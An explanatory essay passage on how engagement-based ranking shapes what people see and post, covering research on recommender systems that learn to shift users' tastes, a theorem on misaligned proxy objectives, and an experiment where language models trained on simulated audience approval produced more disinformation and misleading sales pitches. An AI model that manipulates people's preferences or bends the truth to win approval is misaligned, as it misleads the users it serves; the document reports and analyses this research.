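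Engagement is a nearly safe target when no item is very hard to put down and all items have about the same value. A platform can check this by asking people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. In the numerical example, longer visits are worth more on average when *p* is 0.5, visits of every length are worth exactly 1 on average when *p* is 0.9, and longer visits are worth less when *p* is higher still. The platform can also insert a break into the feed, which gives people who are merely stuck a chance to leave while those who still want more carry on. A sharp drop in use suggests that many were stuck.

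Each suggestion added to a menu is another chance to tempt the viewer. If each has a 20 per cent chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options. A platform that chooses the number of suggestions by engagement will therefore tend to show more than is good for the viewer, although Kleinberg and his co-authors also constructed a case in which it shows too few.

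### Why serving only salad doesn't work

Finding out what people value and recommending it often fails to solve the problem, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, from Netflix when it still posted DVDs, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

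In their model every item has an enrichment value and a temptation value. The user picks whichever option has the highest weighted average of the two, and the options include whatever the user could be doing off the platform. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long classic film | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Lighter documentary | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
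| Scrolling on another app | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |

A platform that recommends only the film loses the user to the other app, so the user ends up with an enrichment of 2. If it recommends the documentary, the user gets 6. On a plane with no internet, the film would be the better recommendation. The best recommendation depends on what else the person could be doing, and for a student who is putting off revision, it may be best to recommend nothing. A platform funded by advertising has a reason to recommend something anyway, because it loses revenue when the student leaves.

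Anwar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but not on a live service. It did better than methods that ignored temptation and methods that recommended by enrichment alone. Their model fits Netflix and YouTube, where people choose what to watch, better than X or Facebook, where seeing a post more or less means consuming it.

### What happens to the things nobody counts

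Adding more measures to the target can fail to fix the problem as long as something important is still missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about why in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about several things but gives an automated system a target that counts only some of them. They assume that the designer always wants more of each thing, that resources are limited, and that cutting back on any one thing leaves room for more of another. The target never changes, and the system pushes it as high as it will go.

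If the process settles, everything left out of the target ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by cutting one of those things a little and using the freed resources for something the target includes, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions that together make it a disaster. First, pushing far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is usually true when each additional unit of a thing brings less benefit or uses more resources than the last. Second, at least one uncounted thing must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the designer eventually ends up worse off than at the start, with no limit to how much worse.

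Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the idea with a recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The target counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. With an invented starting point, and no quantity allowed below zero, the system could move like this:

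| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises throughout, while the true total rises by a quarter and then falls below its starting value. A company that checked halfway would find that the target had worked well. The final loss is modest here only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

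The result does not hold if the system can improve its target without affecting anything else, and it may not hold if the designer keeps revising the target to count whatever matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision brings steady improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. Platforms do revise their formulas, but they can be slow to do so, as Facebook was with the angry reaction.

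The most questionable assumption is that everything competes for the same resources. If variety keeps people interested, a platform gains nothing by cutting it. The theorem also gives no timescale, so we can't use it to judge whether any existing platform is past its peak. But it does reveal a gap in the idea of a well-meaning platform, because even perfect knowledge of what satisfies each user would leave out effects on everyone else, including whether the public hears about the things it needs to decide on.

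### Users who become easier to please

Everything so far has assumed that people's tastes are fixed. A system trained on long-run engagement can also increase engagement by changing them. Suppose someone with mixed interests clicks ten times per visit on a varied feed. If the feed shows only football, they click eight times per visit for the first ten visits, then become a keener fan and click fourteen times per visit. The varied feed gets more clicks over ten visits (100 to 80), but the football feed gets more over thirty (360 to 300). A system trained on the longer period would learn to create football fans without anyone asking it to.

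Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this kind of effect, which occurs when an algorithm changes the data it later receives. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can score higher because it has become better at predicting, or because its readers have become easier to predict. Their interests may have changed, or the unpredictable readers may have left. One might hope to prevent this by training the system to consider only the immediate result.

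Krueger and his co-authors tested that hope in a small game, in which cooperating took away half a point immediately and added a full point on the next turn. As intended, programs trained only on immediate reward almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. These programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. Earlier cooperation had raised some programs' scores by the time of the comparison, so the researchers copied those programs.

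The same team built a toy news site with simulated readers. Showing a topic at the top of the page always increased a reader's interest in it, so some drift was certain. Selecting among 20 competing recommenders made readers' interests change faster and by more overall. Companies that try out many versions of a feed and keep the winners do something similar, so a ban on long-term planning inside the ranking model might not be enough.

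Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also used simulated users. They made people with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to engage, and started everyone off with different tastes. They then compared a system trained on long-run engagement with a short-sighted one:

| System | Engagement | Value by users' initial tastes |
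|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by moving people towards things that were originally worth nothing to them. The short-sighted system moved them the same way, but less far. The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30 per cent, which a commercial platform would notice. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that the system would act on its incentive to shift tastes. Their figures therefore show that the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is on a real platform.

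### What experiments on real people add

Direct field evidence is scarce, partly because platforms rarely publish the experiments that could settle the question (*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, 2025). *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the most relevant field experiment. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips telling viewers that it was late. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of its users until each had received one.

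Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent compared with the control group, and total use by 2.18 per cent. The rise in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose 3.9 per cent above its usual level, while the shares for current affairs and books fell 1.3 and 2.4 per cent below theirs. These shares were small and changed only slightly, but nobody at the platform had intended to show people less news.

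Luo and colleagues argue that the system discovered tastes people already had. On their account, it had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment and corrected its estimate when they responded to one clip. Topics popular with celebrity fans gained the most, which fits this account. But users also played a larger share of the system's recommendations in almost every category, which could mean that the matches were better or that people's appetite had grown. The main outcomes measure usage and feed content, so they can't show whether users were glad to be watching late at night. In the chips-and-salad model's terms, nobody knows whether *v* or *p* went up.

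Evidence that recommendations change tastes comes from the laboratory. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), volunteers heard music after a cue predicting whether they would like it. The cues shifted their ratings, particularly when the volunteers had learned to trust the system. This is a much smaller effect than reshaping someone's interests over several years. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which combined TikTok viewing histories donated by users with controlled user studies, found that users like change and that their interests never converge. This is evidence against the simplest fear, that feeds steadily narrow people's tastes. Tastes could still drift in a direction that suits the platform, but nobody has yet shown this happening on a real service.

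### Is the reflective self the real one?

Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. They acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective and don't argue for it at length. A critic could reply that people say they want documentaries because that is the respectable answer, but that what they actually enjoy is what they choose on impulse. If so, engagement may be a better guide to welfare than the model implies.

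The model is open to criticism here because it gives no value to the pleasure of unwanted items. Suppose each one brings a momentary pleasure worth *h*, so that it lowers the visit's value by 1 − *h* instead of 1. The 29-item visit is then worth 10 − 19(1 − *h*), which is positive if *h* is more than about 0.47. So a visit that the reflective self would refuse could be worthwhile overall. But as long as *h* is below 1, every additional unwanted item makes the visit worse, and a platform that maximises session length will still keep people too long. The critic has to claim that the scrolling was at least as good as whatever the person gave up for it. That is sometimes true, but it's hard to believe of someone who has set a timer to make themselves stop.

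Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe the conflict more carefully by considering people's preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed this taste would be helping. They criticise Carroll and colleagues' penalty because it discourages welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. They also point out that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to be rid of it. On this view, a platform should find out which habits people want to keep instead of always siding with the reflective self.

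Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are a better target than ordinary preferences because they are more stable. But a stable preference can still be unwise, and a recommender could try to change meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easy that would be. If it were easy, surveys would be a much weaker check, because the feed would have helped shape the answers.

The dripping tap example doesn't depend on any of this. The person watching the padded repair videos only wants to fix the tap, and a platform that judged its success by viewing time would still recommend the padded ones.

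## What does engagement ranking reward creators for making?

Ranking a feed by engagement affects which posts people see and, over time, which posts get made. Creators, meaning anyone who makes things for a feed, from newspapers to teenagers with a phone, watch what does well and make more of it, as the Facebook memo about BuzzFeed predicted.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies this as a game in which each creator's best choice depends on what the others do. Its results are more surprising than the usual complaint that clickbait drives out good work.

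### A contest between quality and tricks

In the game, each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Quality is effort that benefits the user, such as checking facts. Tricks are anything that raises engagement at the user's expense, such as a misleading thumbnail or a gratuitous insult. Both raise engagement, but tricks do it with less effort. Users skip any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows each user the remaining item with the highest engagement, and only that item's creator earns anything.

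Suppose a unit of quality costs the creator 1 and a unit of tricks costs 0.2. Engagement is quality plus tricks, and the user's benefit is quality minus half the tricks. A creator can reach an engagement of 3 in several ways:

| Quality | Tricks | Creator's cost | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.6 | −1.5 |

Content made only of tricks takes the least work to make, but nobody will consume it. The easiest item to make that people will still consume has a quality of 1 and tricks of 2, and it gives the user nothing. An honest creator has to do more than twice as much work to get the same engagement, and the platform gives no advantage for the extra work.

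Suppose a rival wants to beat an engagement of 3. Tricks cost less than quality, but the user is already on the point of leaving, and each additional unit of tricks takes away half a unit of the user's benefit. The rival has to replace that with half a unit of quality. An engagement of 6 therefore takes a quality of 2 and tricks of 4, and costs 2.8. Quality and tricks rise together because the rival needs tricks to win the contest and quality to keep the user from leaving. That would explain the carefully researched documentary with a gaping face on its thumbnail. Its maker may hate the face, but without it the slot would go to an equally good video that had one.

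Immorlica and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no creator can gain by changing only their own content. The proof assumes that tricks take some effort or money and that all users tolerate them equally. If tolerance varies, the pattern holds among the items aimed at each kind of user but not necessarily across all items.

### When everyone competes this way

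Suppose two creators compete, and being shown is worth 4.2 to the winner. A creator who always spent the same amount would lose to a rival who spent slightly more, so in equilibrium each picks a budget at random, with every amount from 0 to 4.2 equally likely. Every budget in that range breaks even on average. For example, a creator who spends 2.1 has a half chance of winning 4.2. Each unit of quality comes with two units of tricks, and together they cost 1.4, so quality ranges from 0 to 3. The platform shows the stronger of the two items, and its quality averages 2, two thirds of the maximum.

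The same calculation gives the results for other prices, and for a platform that could somehow rank by quality alone:

| Platform ranks by | Cost of a unit of tricks | Average quality shown | Average engagement | Average benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Quality | Any | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

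When tricks for gaming a ranking take more effort, average quality falls. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all users have the same tolerance for tricks. Creators compete until their total effort matches the value of winning, and they still need the tricks, so harder tricks leave less effort for quality. The paper concludes that publishing a ranking formula may improve what users see, because it saves creators the effort of working out how to game it.

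This conclusion is fragile because the theorem assumes that tricks always cost less than quality. In the example, if a unit of tricks cost more than 1, creators would stop using them and average quality would jump back to 2.8. Raising the cost of tricks therefore lowers average quality up to that point but greatly improves it once the cost passes 1. Low-cost tricks also don't guarantee quality when users differ. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with free tricks and *N* very different kinds of user, in which average quality is at most 1/*N* of the value of being shown, compared with two thirds under quality ranking.

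A penalty for tricks in the ranking formula has a similar threshold. If the platform counted each unit of tricks as only half a unit of engagement, every score would fall, but creators would still reach a high score with the least effort by making two units of tricks for each unit of quality. The credit for tricks would have to drop below 0.2, the effort they take relative to quality, before honest work took less effort. If real feeds resemble this model, small adjustments to the weights may have little effect on what creators make.

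Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This doesn't happen in the table, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that it can't happen in this version of the game if users are all alike. It does happen in their example with two creators, tricks that take no effort, and many kinds of user with widely separated tolerances. A post lurid enough to win the tolerant users drives away the less tolerant ones, so each creator has to aim at a small part of the audience, which doesn't justify much effort on quality. Under quality ranking, both creators compete for everybody. A platform that makes its money from engagement could then earn more by ranking for quality, although it can't observe quality directly and would have to estimate it, for instance from occasional user feedback.

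Users can also end up worse off than if the platform picked at random from the posts they would accept. This can happen only if a post made with no effort has some value, as a friend's unedited snapshot might. If such a post is worth 1 to the user, random selection gives the user 1, because creators have no reason to add anything. Under engagement ranking they add tricks, and with the numbers above (two creators, tricks at 0.2) the average benefit falls to about 0.003. If effortless posts are worth nothing, both systems leave users with zero. When users differ, either system can be better for them. The example doesn't make random selection a good alternative, since nobody makes anything good under it.

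The game's most important assumption is that users can judge an item perfectly before they consume it, whereas clickbait works because they can't. If people find out that a video is empty only after watching it, its maker doesn't need to add any quality to make up for the tricks, at least until viewers learn to avoid the channel. The game probably describes established creators, whose audiences know what to expect, better than it describes unfamiliar creators whom viewers come across in a feed.

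### Angry posts and favourites on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. Participants saw the top ten posts from their ranked feed and from a chronological one, and rated how angry each post's author seemed from 0 to 4. The researchers used anger to measure tricks and the number of favourites (now called likes) to measure quality.

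Angrier posts tended to have more favourites, but only weakly. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For political posts, it was 0.09 and 0.14 respectively, and for non-political posts in the chronological feed it was indistinguishable from zero. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that people used the anger scale differently, which would make a stronger relationship look weaker.

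A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, the correlation would appear even if angry posts were no better made than calm ones. The data fit the theorem, but they also fit the ordinary view that outrage attracts engagement.

### Ranking as a selection environment

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes the argument about supply without the mathematics. Ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what spreads, and this gradually changes the information available to everyone. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment", and it can do damage even if no particular post persuades anyone.

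This commentary starts from two experiments with different results. Users' attitudes barely changed in the 2020 test on Facebook and Instagram, but the ranked feed shifted some opinions in the experiment on X. Both experiments studied how a feed affects its readers. The results are consistent with an effect on what creators make, but they aren't evidence of one.

Experiments that compare groups of users would miss even a large effect of ranking on what authors write, because both groups read authors who write for the ranked feed. A null result for readers is therefore little evidence about this effect, and it shouldn't be taken as a sign of hidden damage. The effect needs its own test, such as changing what a random group of authors is rewarded for and recording what they write.

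In the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, Munger similarly argues, from a model of supply and demand, that audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. That feedback includes both money and the pleasure of being liked. In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, Törnberg (2026) applies the idea to politicians, journalists and movements, who have to compete for attention whether or not they like the terms. In Törnberg's view, this competition favours the radical right, because threats, enemies and broken taboos attract attention most efficiently and the radical right is willing to break taboos that liberal democracies spent decades building.

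The general argument is plausible, and the European parties' complaints to Facebook fit it, but politicians had other reasons to turn nasty in the same years. The selection effect of ranking would be easier to see in a setting without elections, grudges or rival explanations.

### Language models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came close to that by training language models, programs that generate text, on an audience's approval. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote competing posts about it. Twenty simulated readers, each with a short biography and all played by another model, GPT-4o-mini, said what they thought of the posts and chose the one they preferred.

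El and Zou tried two training methods. One taught the model to imitate the posts that won a majority, and the other also taught it to predict the readers' comments. They trained on 1,024 articles and tested on 1,024 new ones, instructing the models to stay truthful. They then had GPT-4o check the posts for disinformation, meaning claims that the article didn't support.

| Model and training | Win rate against untrained version | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
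|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, winners only | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Llama, winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure is that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Engagement rose to 7.5 percentage points above an even contest, while disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is still nearly triple, although disinformation was not a training goal. Llama also became more popular, but it produced less disinformation than before.

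The distortions can be small. An article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, but a trained model's post gave the number as 80. The simulated readers saw only the posts, so they could not tell which figure was correct. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers have other knowledge and might penalize made-up claims. Sometimes they would, but few people scrolling past a post about Quetta would know the death toll.

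The other tasks gave more consistent results. Both models misrepresented products more often in sales pitches for electronics, and used more populist language and disinformation in campaign statements, whichever kind of training they received. Of the ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour, counting both kinds of training together, only Llama's social media disinformation went down.

El and Zou then repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, instead of by biography. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19 and 18 per cent. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose by 77 per cent for Qwen when it trained on comments as well as winners, and fell in the other three cases. The untrained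 Qwen's rate was 2.70 per cent in these tests, compared with 1.66 per cent in the first set, so chance may account for some of the original rise.

El and Zou also tested sales pitches on real people, but not social media posts. Participants compared pitches by Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This suggests that pitches that win simulated approval also appeal to human buyers, at least for electronics. It doesn't show that people preferred the trained pitches because of the false claims.

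The experiment supports a limited version of the selection argument. Rewarding approval can make messages less truthful without anyone wanting that result, depending on the writer and the audience. Commercial safeguards cover only part of the problem. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model for the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

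### Fifty videos a week

Generative AI also changes the contest by making it easy to enter many times. People call much of the output "slop". *Why Slop Matters* (2026) says the word has no sharp boundary but proposes three typical features: slop looks competent without having much substance, it takes little effort to make, and its makers can produce it in bulk.

In 2024, Tang and Wikström of Queensland University of Technology described how platforms' payments for viral posts had created an industry of people using AI to collect them. A TikTok search for "pet dance motorcycle" brought up hundreds of AI-generated videos. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) summarises ethnographic research on people who make such videos in China. A typical creator could produce more than 50 a week, and some reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. Successful clips could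 get more than 100,000 views, and some formats had accumulated tens of millions. A creator who made 50 videos a week and earned those sums would get roughly 12 to 32 dollars per video, too little to pay for much filming or fact-checking.

Posting in bulk works because a creator needs only a few hits. Suppose a carefully made video has a 5 per cent chance of going viral and an AI video has a 0.5 per cent chance. Someone who posts one careful video a week can expect a hit about every 20 weeks, while someone who posts 50 AI videos a week can expect one about every four weeks. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 accounts that posted in bulk to improve their odds with the recommendation systems. The quality and tricks game doesn't include this strategy because each creator in it makes only one item.

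Platforms have reasons to tolerate the practice. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund slop through their payment programmes for creators while developing their own AI tools. A Facebook vice president has said that the company treats such material the same as human work, but treating each post equally favours whoever can make the most posts. YouTube has clarified that its policy on repetitive content covers mass-produced videos, though Casey Fiesler, who studies technology policy at the University of Colorado, told Michigan Public (2025) that nothing in the change explicitly targets AI.

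Estimates of the volume of AI content are enormous, but they are a poor guide to how much attention it gets. *Measured from the feed* (2026) puts the number of AI videos generated each year at 6.2 billion or more. It measured a rate of about 133 million a year on two services and took the rest from companies' published counts, including 3.8 billion for xAI's Grok Imagine. Many of these videos may never have reached a public feed. For text, Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* points out that human work still makes up an outsized share of what people read.

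China's short dramas are the clearest case of AI material that attracts viewers as well as being produced in bulk. Companies released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, and 95 per cent were AI-generated, according to trade association figures reported by Sixth Tone. In May, 89 of the top 100 animation titles on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were AI-generated, according to Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times. Animation is an easy category for AI, and a popular cartoon isn't slop just because it was made with AI. Viewers may like these shows as much as the ones they replaced, but the rankings can't be used to tell, because they count the same views that the makers were competing for.

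## How does competition for status shape what people post?

Most people who post on social media never earn money from it, but they still compete for likes, followers and the good opinion of people they know. A status market is a setting where people compete for recognition from peers or followers and adjust what they produce to win it.

Sociologists developed the idea to explain ordinary business. Joel Podolny defined a producer's status as the perceived quality of its products relative to its competitors', and argued that buyers rely on status most when they can't judge quality for themselves. Patrik Aspers contrasted markets that have an agreed standard of quality with status markets such as fashion photography, where the value of a picture depends largely on who took it and who bought it. Social media also lack an agreed standard for a good joke or a sound opinion on immigration, so people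 judge these by who posted them and how others responded.

Recognition is also relative. Someone who gets two hundred likes will be proud if their peers get twenty, but embarrassed if their peers get two thousand. If everybody's likes double, nobody's standing improves. Platforms make the comparison easy by displaying the counts, and people tend to follow them. *Beyond Likes* (2025) found in a preregistered user study that feedback from peers, such as likes and upvotes, made people's choice of comments conform more to what was popular. People can compete for status without money at stake, as journalists do for the esteem of other journalists.

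### Learning from likes

People can adapt to a status market without any strategy, simply by repeating what went better than they expected. Psychologists describe this kind of learning with a simple rule:

new tendency = old tendency + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

Suppose 10 per cent of a user's posts are indignant. The user expects 10 likes for a post, but the indignant ones get 20. Each unexpected like raises the tendency to post indignantly by one percentage point, and after each indignant post the user's expectation moves halfway towards the latest result. With these invented numbers, the tendency develops like this:

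| Indignant post | Likes expected | Likes received | Gap | New tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| Second | 15 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Third | 17.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 27.5% |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 20 | 1.25 | 28.75% |

The user's tendency to post indignantly levels off at 30 per cent because the user now expects the 20 likes that each indignant post gets. It would rise further only if posts again got more likes than expected, perhaps because the user gained new followers or used harsher language. If the likes fell back to 10, the tendency would gradually return to 10 per cent under the same rule. But if people learn less from disappointments than from pleasant surprises, a lucky week could change their habits permanently.

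*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the time between people's posts fits this kind of learning. In the model, posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing likes, so people should post sooner when likes are plentiful, much as a laboratory rat presses a lever faster when food comes more often.

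The data covered about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. When Instagram users' estimated rate of reward was high, the time between their posts was about 18 per cent (roughly eight hours) shorter. On the forums, the difference was between 8 and 18 per cent. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the learning model described the timing of posts better than a model in which likes had no effect.

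A good holiday could produce both more photographs and more likes, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. In a 25-minute session, 176 people posted memes and received 0 to 9 likes per post in one half and 10 to 19 in the other. They waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when they were getting fewer likes. The researchers drew the numbers at random, so likes affected the pace of posting even when they were unrelated to the memes' quality. The experiment doesn't show whether likes change what people post.

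A later study by Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, suggests that reward learning is only part of the explanation. They compared seven models on data from 2,696 Twitter users, reserving 1,558 of them for a preregistered check. The best model combined learning from likes with habit, the tendency to keep posting at a recent pace whatever the response. It also fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People who posted more often were somewhat more habitual, while younger people and women responded more to likes. If this pattern holds for what people post as well as how often, likes may have less influence on the frequent posters who fill the feed than on occasional posters.

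### Does approval make people angrier?

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. The researchers used a program trained on 26,000 labelled tweets to identify moral outrage. They then compared how much outrage each person expressed on a given day with the likes and shares their outrage had received the day before, controlling for how much they tweeted, how many followers they had and how many likes and shares their other tweets had received.

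When feedback on people's outrage doubled, they tended to express 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day, or 102 to 103 outraged tweets where they would otherwise have posted 100. Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect can add up over time and across a network, and that it could be larger for political leaders, whose feedback can far more than double. But the effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, as the learning rule predicts once expectations catch up, so compounding 2 per cent a day over a year would be a mistake.

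People in the Kavanaugh group whose outrage got less feedback than usual posted less of it the next day, but the United group showed no reliable effect. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than a lack of them, which would make outrage easier to learn than to unlearn.

People whose networks were more ideologically extreme also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and their outrage depended less on feedback. They may have learned their network's norms from their feeds, or outraged people may have chosen to follow each other. To separate these explanations, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from their supposed new network. Three quarters of these tweets expressed outrage for one group, and none did for the other. Participants then chose 30 times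 between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible.

On the first turn, before they had received any likes, people who had seen the outraged feed chose outrage by about five to one. Those who had seen the neutral feed chose neutral tweets, but by less than two to one. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and both groups chose it more often over successive turns. In the second, each group got more likes for matching its feed, and people in the neutral group learned to post more neutral tweets. So likes can encourage neutral posts as well as outraged ones, depending on what the audience likes. But participants in both experiments were told to seek likes, so the results can't show how much people care about likes without that instruction.

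Later tests on hate speech, as distinct from outrage, have given mixed results. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. Upvotes on a hateful post predicted a lower chance of hate in the author's next post but more hate over the following week, possibly because people often post again before they have seen all their upvotes. Markowitz and Taylor also describe a study of Gab, a similar network, that found no link between likes on hateful posts and the toxicity of later ones, and a study of X that found likes were followed by more hate. All three studies are observational, so they can't rule out that something else, such as an election, caused both the hate and the likes or upvotes.

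Politicians are a natural group to study because their jobs depend on approval. Markowitz and Taylor describe a study by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues of more than 1.2 million tweets by members of the US government. Uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones, and Frimer's team concluded that politicians had learned from this and "doubled down". But politicians may also turn nasty to please donors or because an opponent did so first, so likes may be only one of several reasons.

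### Talking morally to impress

Moral grandstanding is the use of moral talk to seek status. Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, compare it with lying, which depends on whether the speaker means to deceive. Two people can post the same denunciation of an injustice, but only the one who is largely trying to impress others is grandstanding, even if that person sincerely believes every word. So nobody can identify grandstanding in a post from its wording alone. Readers are also poor judges of what lies behind a post, since they overestimate how outraged the writer feels (Brady, Luo and colleagues, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*).

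Grubbs and colleagues asked people in six surveys about their motives for moral talk, and distinguished two ways of seeking status through it. People who seek prestige want others to admire their views, while people who seek dominance want to shame or silence opponents. A national sample of 2,519 American adults averaged 4.86 for prestige and 2.33 for dominance on a scale from 1 to 7.

In a smaller survey, 296 people answered again a month later. Those who had scored higher on dominance reported more conflict over politics and morals, even after accounting for personality and earlier conflict. Those who had scored higher on prestige more often said they had grown closer to others over these matters. But the two motives together explained only an additional 3.5 per cent of the variation in conflict.

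The prestige scale may count some people who aren't grandstanding. A sincere campaigner would also agree with one of the survey's statements, "I hope that my beliefs cause other people to want to share those beliefs." The scale may also miss people who are unaware of their vanity or unwilling to admit it. The surveys support the claim that some people use moral talk to gain status and that these people get into more arguments. They don't show what share of angry posts is grandstanding, or whether likes lead to more grandstanding.

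### Held to the views of existing followers

Audience capture occurs when a creator can no longer depart from what their followers expect. Suppose an illustrator's usual comics get 50,000 likes and a drawing in a new style gets 10,000. By the learning rule, the new drawing is a disappointment because it falls 40,000 likes short of what the illustrator expected, even though an unknown artist would be delighted with 10,000. People who would prefer the new style have had no reason to follow the illustrator yet.

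The evidence for audience capture comes mostly from individual cases. Julianna Pillemer, an organisational psychologist at New York University, and her colleagues interviewed 54 artists and musicians with large online followings. In *The creator economy is headed for $500 billion* (Pillemer, 2026), she describes Mark, an illustrator with millions of followers, who had "built an empire of relatable comics" but had come to hate drawing them. Others spoke of flattening themselves to suit their audience. Some eventually escaped this pressure by spending less time on the platform and setting clearer limits with followers, while still caring about them.

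The interviews also suggest that people post for more than praise. An artist called Maya found criticism easier to cope with than messages saying that her work had got people through a death or a divorce. Some creators at their lowest could no longer take in praise, yet still felt bound to their audience. That fits Lindström and colleagues' finding that Instagram users with more followers got less out of each like. People may keep posting because they fear losing their audience, even after the pleasure of gaining it has worn off.

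Pillemer's interviews show what audience capture feels like, but not how common it is or how much it changes what people make. They also concern artists, while the usual worry is about political commentators who drift towards their most extreme fans. *Audience Capture*, by Jurg, Tuters and colleagues, examines how audiences influence the political identity of political YouTubers. Audience capture also overlaps with ordinary market research. The makers of micro-dramas in *Audience in the Loop* (2026), for example, consult charts, platform data, comments and live chat at every stage of production.

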